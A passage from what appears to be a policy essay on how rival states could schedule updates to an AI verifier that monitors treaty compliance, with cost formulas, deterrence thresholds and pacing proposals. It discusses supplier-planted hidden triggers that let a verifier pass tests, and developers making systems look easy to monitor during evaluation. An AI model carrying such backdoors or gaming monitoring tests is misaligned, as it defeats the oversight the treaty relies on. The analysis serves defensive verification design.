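In other ways, the camera was the easier case. The new camera had to meet the same 30-centimetre limit as the old one, and experts could confirm this by photographing black and white bars on the ground. A new verifier is supposed to be more capable than the old one, and no similar test target exists for hidden behaviour. The delay also did little harm, because film in 2014 could still show a tank as clearly as in 1992. At the current rate, the best AI systems would gain 112 points on Epoch AI's index in eight years, so a verifier left unchanged for that long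 would be useless for most of its judgements.

### Approving types of change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can avoid a full negotiation over every change to a medical device by approving a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices two years later.

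In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and promise to release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed test set. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without a new application. A change outside the plan generally needs a fresh review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

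Two states could sort updates in the same way.

| Update | What the states could agree in advance | What still needs examination |
|---|---|---|
| More scoring passes per file | The dates and the number of passes | Whether the threshold still gives the agreed false alarm rate |
| New instructions | Which topics the text may cover | The text itself, and its effect on archived cases |
| Retraining on agreed data | The training code and the pass mark | The data, a rerun of the training and an audit |
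| A different model | The tests, deadlines and eligible sources | Nearly everything |

Setting the pass mark in the treaty years ahead mainly helps with bargaining, because neither side knows which of them a particular update will favour. A state that objects later also has to point to a failed test. Labour costs fall too, because the examiners can prepare their tools before the candidate arrives.

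Under American law, a manufacturer seeking clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the version that the FDA originally authorised, without the changes made later under a plan. A treaty should similarly require every version to be compared with the first one. If each update were compared only with the last and could be up to 2 points worse at some task, five updates could add up to a 10-point loss.

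Unlike two rival states, the FDA has legal authority over the manufacturer and can act against a device that turns out to be harmful. Device makers rarely have a reason to build in a secret fault, whereas states under a treaty have to plan for a supplier that does. A model with a hidden trigger could pass every performance test in an approved plan. Advance approval therefore suits small changes best, and does little to reduce the risk of tampering when the states replace the whole model.

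### The cost of refusing

A state that refuses an update keeps the old verifier while the monitored systems improve. In the earlier illustration, where those systems gain 200 Elo points a year, the detection rate falls from 76% to 24% in two years. A state that planned to cheat could bring about this decline without tampering with anything, by raising doubts about every successor, and its refusals may look cautious.

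The Open Skies Treaty had a similar problem. *GOP Takes Aim at Surveillance Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that when the House of Representatives tried to block money for American digital cameras, the White House objected that the country would fall behind Russia's upgrades. A state that refused to upgrade its cameras would mostly have weakened its own observation flights. With a shared verifier, one state's refusal keeps both on the old version, and the state that is obeying the treaty loses more.

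The states can compare the two risks. Suppose the old verifier now catches 60% of violations and the new one would catch 80%, unless it contained a hidden trigger, in which case it would catch none of its supplier's violations. If *q* is the risk of a trigger that remains after the examination, the rival should expect the new version to catch 80% × (1 − *q*) of the supplier's violations. This is higher than 60% as long as *q* is below 25%. If examiners find 58% of triggers, refusing the update is the better choice only if the rival thought a trigger was more than about 44% likely before the examination.

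A prudent state would probably set its limit well below 25%. An outdated verifier misses some violations by both sides, but a compromised one would protect only the supplier, which could save the trigger for its most serious violation. Still, an objecting state that does this calculation has to say how likely it thinks tampering is and how much detection it would give up to avoid that risk.

Asking the objecting state which model it would accept also helps. If it names one from a neutral source, the other side can examine that model. If it rejects every source, including its own developers, it probably has other reasons for preferring the old verifier.

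The treaty could discourage refusals without forcing any state to accept a model it distrusts. For instance, once a candidate had passed the agreed tests, human inspectors could read an extra 20 random files a month from any state that still rejected it. A state with honest doubts might accept the extra inspections for a few months. But a rival could offer a dubious model just to gain access to those files, so the extra inspections should apply only to candidates that neither state built.

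## Choosing the update interval

Two calculations can help the states choose an update interval. One adds the harm from missed violations to the loss of trust caused by updates, and finds the interval with the lowest yearly total. The other estimates how long a verifier stays good enough to deter a state from cheating. For the example verifier, the interval with the lowest total is about 12 months, but the verifier deters cheating for less than four months of service. Nobody has measured the inputs for a real treaty, so the numbers in both calculations are illustrative.

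### The interval with the lowest average cost

Let *K* be the full trust cost of one update, and *D* the harm from a year in which the verifier misses every violation. The miss rate rises by *s* a year. If the states update every *T* years, updates cost them *K*/*T* a year. The miss rate climbs by *sT* over each interval, so on average it is *sT*/2 higher than at the start. In total,

yearly cost = *K*/*T* + *DsT*/2 + constant

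The constant is the harm from violations that even a new version misses. A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, so −*K*/*T*² + *Ds*/2 = 0, which gives

*T* = √(2*K* ÷ (*Ds*))

In the earlier illustration, detection falls from 76% to 50% in a year, so *s* is 0.26. Suppose *D* is 8*K*, meaning that the harm from a year without a working verifier equals the cost of eight updates. Then *T* is √(2 ÷ 2.08) = 0.98 years, or about 12 months.

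| Interval | Updates, per year | Added misses, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.00*K* | 0.26*K* | 4.26*K* |
| 6 months | 2.00*K* | 0.52*K* | 2.52*K* |
| 12 months | 1.00*K* | 1.04*K* | 2.04*K* |
| 24 months | 0.50*K* | 2.08*K* | 2.58*K* |

Updating twice or half as often as is ideal raises these costs by only about a quarter. This helps because the states can only guess how *D* compares with *K*. If *D* were 32*K*, four times the first guess, the best interval would halve to six months.

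The approval lag raises the cost but doesn't change the best interval. A version that is already four months old when it enters service misses about 9% more of the violations for as long as it is used. That adds roughly 0.7*K* a year, so a faster examination would be worth paying a fair amount for.

### Ageing machines and ageing models

Factory engineers have long used the same calculation. *After-Tax Equipment Replacement Analysis with Technology Change* (Jones, 1982) describes the simplest version, which is to find the service life that minimizes a machine's average yearly cost, counting both its price and its running costs. If running costs rise by a fixed amount *g* each year, the best service life is √(2 × price ÷ *g*), which is the same formula with different variable names.

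In 1949, George Terborgh of the Machinery and Allied Products Institute published a method that also accounted for a machine's growing inferiority to newer ones. The method compares replacing the machine now with waiting a year for a better successor. Terborgh called predictions about future machines "forecasting ghosts". He thought his formula suited minor investments better than major ones, and he excluded equipment that fails suddenly, such as light bulbs. Both limits may apply to a verifier, because it is a major investment and might fail almost as suddenly when a new kind of AI system appears.

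*Equipment Capital Budgeting with Technological Progress* (Adkins and Paxson, 2011) concludes that foreseen progress lengthens the best time between replacements and unforeseen progress shortens it. A buyer who knows that a better machine is coming has a reason to wait for it. Similarly, states choosing which model to examine may want to wait if a much stronger open-weight model is due in a month. But the progress that produces a better verifier also makes the current one miss more, whereas a factory's machine works as well as before when better ones come on the market.

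Software companies face a closer version of the problem when they decide when to retrain a model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of retraining to the cost of errors, much as above, and prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the cheapest schedule:

*n* ≤ *H* − √(*α*/*δ*)

*H* is the number of periods in the plan. *α* is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting everything wrong for one period, and *δ* is the most the error rate can change when the verifier is trained one period later. With monthly periods, the treaty example has an *α* of 1.5 and a *δ* of about 0.022, so √(*α*/*δ*) is about 8.3. Over a year, at most three updates could be worth their cost. If the treaty had nine months left, the limit would fall below one and the states should keep the verifier they have. Regol and colleagues also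 warn that the ratio of the two costs can be hard to determine, even for a company that pays both in money.

The harm from an old model also depends on the cases it receives. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) calls this harm the "staleness cost" and notes that it stays small if the model receives few cases of the kind it has become unreliable on. For example, a verifier that can't read a new style of agent transcript does little harm until such transcripts start to arrive.

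### How long the verifier deters cheating

The average-cost calculation assumes that violations arrive at a steady rate whatever the verifier does. That is reasonable for careless violations, but a state considering a deliberate one will take the detection rate into account.

Suppose a violation gains the state *G* if the verifier misses it and loses the state *F* if the verifier catches it. At a detection rate of *p*, the state can expect to gain (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*. This is negative only if

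*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *F*)

If *G* is 3 and *F* is 2, the verifier has to catch more than 60% of violations. Under the Elo formula, its detection rate falls to this threshold after

*t* = (*A* − 400 × log₁₀(*G*/*F*)) ÷ *r*

*A* is the verifier's lead at the task when the states fix its weights, and *r* is the number of points the monitored systems gain each year. If the lead is 200 points and the monitored systems gain 200 a year, *t* is (200 − 70) ÷ 200 = 0.65 years, or about 7.8 months.

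If approval takes four months, the verifier's detection rate has fallen to 68% by the time it enters service. After another 3.8 months the rate reaches 60% and the verifier stops deterring. To keep detection always above 60%, the states would need to update the verifier every 3.8 months, which would cost about 3.5*K* a year under the earlier formula, compared with 2.04*K* for yearly updates.

If the monitored systems gain 400 points a year instead, the verifier reaches the threshold after 3.9 months, just before it enters service. No update schedule works at that rate, because every new version is already past the threshold on its first day in service.

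These results depend heavily on the penalty.

| Loss if caught (*F*), when *G* is 3 | Detection rate needed | Age at which the verifier falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.6 months |
| 2 | 60% | 7.8 months |
| 3 | 50% | 12 months |
| 4 | 43% | 15 months |

Doubling the penalty from 2 to 4 nearly doubles the verifier's useful life, and a higher penalty might be easier to agree on than a faster examination. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more inspections or the loss of market access. However, some violations may be too valuable to deter this way. If a secret training run could give a decisive lead worth 30, the verifier would have to catch 94% of such runs, and the example verifier catches fewer than that even when new.

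A flag also has to lead to a penalty. If inspectors confirm only nine in ten of the verifier's correct referrals, the verifier has to flag 67% of violations for 60% of violators to face consequences. Its detection rate falls below 67% after 4.8 months, so if approval takes four months, less than one month of useful service remains.

The choice of threshold is partly political. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Deciding whether 60% is enough would involve the same kind of judgement.

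### Why a violator waits

Without the approval lag, detection under yearly updates would fall from 76% to 50% over the year and average about 64%, which is above the 60% threshold. A state that broke the rules on a random day would expect to lose about 0.2 on the scale where *G* is 3. But a state that knew the schedule and waited for the last day would expect to gain 0.5. An average above the threshold is therefore not enough to deter a state that can choose when to break the rules.

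The states should base the update schedule on the lowest detection rate in each cycle. Counting the four-month lag, a verifier updated yearly is 16 months old when it is replaced, and by then it catches about 40% of violations.

Keeping the update dates secret wouldn't help much, because both states have to sign every update and so know how old the current version is and when a successor is nearly ready. Varying the dates makes planning harder only for long violations. A secret six-month training run would probably still be producing records when the next version arrives, but a single banned use of an approved model could be over in a day.

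Waiting is less attractive if the next version rereads saved files from the end of the previous cycle. Suppose the old version catches 50% of violations on its last day, and its successor catches 40% of those the old one missed. Together they catch 50% + 20% = 70%, which is above the threshold again. Rereading works only if late discovery still brings the full penalty. Daley points out that finding a prohibited training run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Rereading would therefore suit violations that a state can still reverse or punish a few months later.

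With a deterrence threshold, short delays in updating also do more harm than the average-cost table suggests. *After-sales services during an asset's lifetime* (2022), a study of when to upgrade equipment, gives an example where an ageing system's cost follows an S-shaped curve. Over a ten-year lifetime, upgrading once after 4.9 years gives a total cost of 0.63, but waiting until year five raises it to 0.78, slightly more than never upgrading.

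### A calendar, a trigger or an overlap

The states could update the verifier on fixed dates or when evidence shows that it has become too outdated. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, many of them with models frozen between retrainings. One rule retrained the model on a fixed schedule, another when the recent error rate crossed a threshold, and a third when a statistical test detected a change in the errors. All had the same limited number of retrainings. The table gives the accuracy of frozen models on artificial data after the data changed.

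| How the data changed | Calendar | Error threshold | Statistical test | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradually | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Back and forth | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The calendar clearly did best when the change was sudden or gradual. Its deficit in the third row could be due to chance. The error threshold reacted to noise and used about two thirds or more of its retrainings before anything had changed. The statistical test retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its allowance under gradual change.

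Dasari used a simple linear classifier that was given the right answer immediately after every prediction. A treaty verifier gets right answers mainly for planted violations, and Dasari expects late answers to make triggers perform even worse. Rare events are also a problem for triggers. In a set of card payments of which 3.5% were fraudulent, the statistical test used up all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. Violations make up 2% of the files in the example facility, so a trigger should depend on planted violations, not on the monthly number of referrals.

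A trigger also has to go off early enough for the examination to finish. If approval took two months instead of four, the monitored systems would gain about 33 points in that time, so the states would have to start the examination when detection had fallen to about 65%. In a test with 200 planted violations, chance can move the result by 7 percentage points either way. A verifier with a true detection rate of 68% would score below 65% in about one test in six. Narrowing the margin to 2 percentage points would take about 2,200 planted violations.

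With a four-month approval lag, the trigger level would be 69%. The verifier enters service at 68%, so the trigger would go off on the first day. The states would then gain nothing from waiting for a failed test and would have to start each examination on a fixed schedule.

Triggers are more useful than a fixed schedule for sudden changes. The states could agree that a new class of system starts an examination immediately. They might define a new class by a 10-point rise in the best public index score since the last freeze, or by a design that lets models do much more reasoning without writing it down. Reasoning models in 2024 would have met such a definition long before the states had enough planted violations to measure the effect on the verifier. The definition has to be numerical wherever possible, since a state that benefits from an old verifier will argue that the new system does not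 belong to a new class.

A calendar schedule can fail when the approval lag is longer than the update interval. In some of Dasari's runs, retraining took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500. No retraining could start while another was in progress, so the system skipped every second one and carried out about 10 of the planned 20. A treaty with updates every 3.8 months would have the same problem if it relied on one team that needed four months for each update. If the team skipped every second date, the real interval would be 7.6 months, and detection would fall to about 51% before each replacement. To keep the 3.8-month interval, the states would need two teams working in parallel or a faster examination.

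The facility could also run the old and new versions on every file and refer the file if either flags it. If each version's threshold allows a false alarm rate of 2.5%, the combined rate can't exceed 5%. A hidden trigger in the new version couldn't cancel the old version's referral, so a state that distrusts the supplier loses very little by accepting the update. If running both versions halved *K*, the cheapest interval would fall from about 12 months to 8. However, the protection weakens as the old version ages, and reading each file costs twice as much.

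A sensible rule would set a maximum interval between updates and add triggers that can only bring an update forward. Dasari lists this kind of combination as future work, so there are no experimental results for it yet. The states would also need to limit how many early updates either side can demand, or false alarms could exhaust the examiners.

### Slow, current and accelerating progress

The table below uses 100 points a year to represent slow progress, 200 for current progress and 400 for accelerating progress. These rates are in roughly the same ratio as the 6, 14 and 26 index points a year discussed earlier.

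| Progress | Cheapest interval | Age at which detection reaches 60% | Useful service after a four-month approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (100 points a year) | 17 months | 15.5 months | 11.5 months |
| Current (200) | 12 months | 7.8 months | 3.8 months |
| Accelerating (400) | 8 months | 3.9 months | None |

When frontier progress doubles in speed, the interval that minimizes average cost shrinks by only about 30%, but the time to the threshold halves. The fixed approval lag then takes up a larger share of that time. The arrangement might no longer deter anyone, yet a state that plans by average cost would think it only needed to update somewhat more often.

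Progress may already be near the point where no update schedule works. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a research non-profit, estimates Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it used to, and would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If the historical rate was 200 points a year, a verifier would have two months of useful service at 1.3 times that rate and none above about 1.9 times. Depending on where the true speed falls in METR's range, a treaty might therefore need hurried updates or fail despite them.

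The estimate measures general progress at one company, and how that progress relates to the ability to hide violations is unknown. For tasks on which stronger systems are no better at concealment, *r* is close to zero and an old verifier could remain adequate for years. The verifier's initial lead matters just as much. At the current rate, each extra 100 points of lead, whether from better tools or better instructions, adds six months before detection falls to 60%. With a lead of only 100 points, detection would fall to that threshold in less than two months.

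With so much uncertainty, the states shouldn't write a single interval into a long-term treaty. Daley argues that work on AI verification needs short cycles that the parties can revise. The states could fix the minimum detection rate in the treaty and recalculate the interval at each update, using the results from the latest planted violations.

### When no interval works

If even frequent updates can't keep detection above the threshold, the states can make up the difference with other kinds of inspection. If the verifier catches a share *p* of violations and other methods independently catch a share *q*, together they catch

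1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Suppose the monitored systems gain 400 points a year and the states update the verifier every four months. Each version is eight months old when it is replaced, and by then it catches about 40% of violations. The other methods would have to catch a third of all violations to bring the total to 60%.

Human inspectors could do that by reading a random third of the files, but that means more than 300 a month, and they would have to recognise every violation. It would also expose far more secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent sources of evidence that don't all require reading files:

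- security features inside AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three methods need the least preparation, since they don't depend on new technology. It is unclear how much they would catch. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. The chip and network methods need substantial research before they could withstand a state's attempts to get around them. Still, a more capable AI model doesn't make an engineer less likely to report a secret project, so some of this evidence should stay reliable for much longer than the verifier.

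Another choice is to give the verifier a narrower task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would check that the monitored runs use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. An old verifier may be unable to work out what an unfamiliar training method is for, but it can probably tell that the method isn't on the list.

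This makes the rule easier to check by banning much harmless work. Developers would have to wait for permission to use any new method, and each addition to the list would be an update to the verifier's instructions. The proposal also restricts research that would endanger verification, and acknowledges that advances in AI would still make the agreement less effective.

### Pacing the frontier to the verifier

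The states could also slow the monitored systems until the verifier catches up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. A treaty could base that level on the verifier's performance. A developer could use a new system only after the verifier had caught at least 60% of the violations that testers planted with the new system's help.

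The earlier formula gives the fastest progress that this rule could allow:

*r* = (*A* − 400 × log₁₀(*G*/*F*)) ÷ (approval lag + update interval)

With the example figures and both times in years, the numerator is about 130 points. If approval takes four months and the states update the verifier yearly, the monitored systems can gain at most 97 points a year. Updating every four months raises the limit to 194. Even then, developers who would otherwise gain 400 points a year would have to give up more than half of that progress.

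Anthropic provided a small example of a developer waiting in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It had decided that its next model required better security and alignment than the company had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

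The delay probably sets capabilities back by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start the next training run with better methods. If a treaty required the same kind of delay, the gap might end up one or two Elo points smaller at the current rate. A delay that stopped progress for six weeks would make it 23 points smaller.

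Rules on how developers use a finished model appear to have more effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. In the meantime, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent.

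A limit on computing power for research could slow progress more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and use no more than 15% to improve capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an AI-driven explosion in research by a year. An old verifier could still add up the chip-hours, but it would need judgement to decide which experiments improve capabilities and which improve safety.

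OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to pacing by the verifier. Developers would accept common limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other ways of pacing, because developers can manipulate the measure. Pachocki notes that perplexity also misses progress made after pretraining. A treaty could avoid some of these problems by using the verifier's detection rate as the milestone, though developers might then make their systems look easy to monitor during the test.

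People disagree about how long such a wait could last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. A treaty that both rivals can verify would address part of Amodei's objection, but the verifier has to work before either side can rely on the other to wait.

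Pacing would slow a state's secret AI project only indirectly, by leaving its developers with weaker public models to help them and fewer published methods to copy. The states would still need other inspections to find the hidden computing power.

Pacing discourages a state from refusing an update, because a refusal also holds back that state's own companies. This incentive is weaker for a state that is behind, which may be happy to see its rival's best systems delayed. The treaty would therefore still need deadlines for the examination and a limit on how long one side's objections can keep a system out of use.
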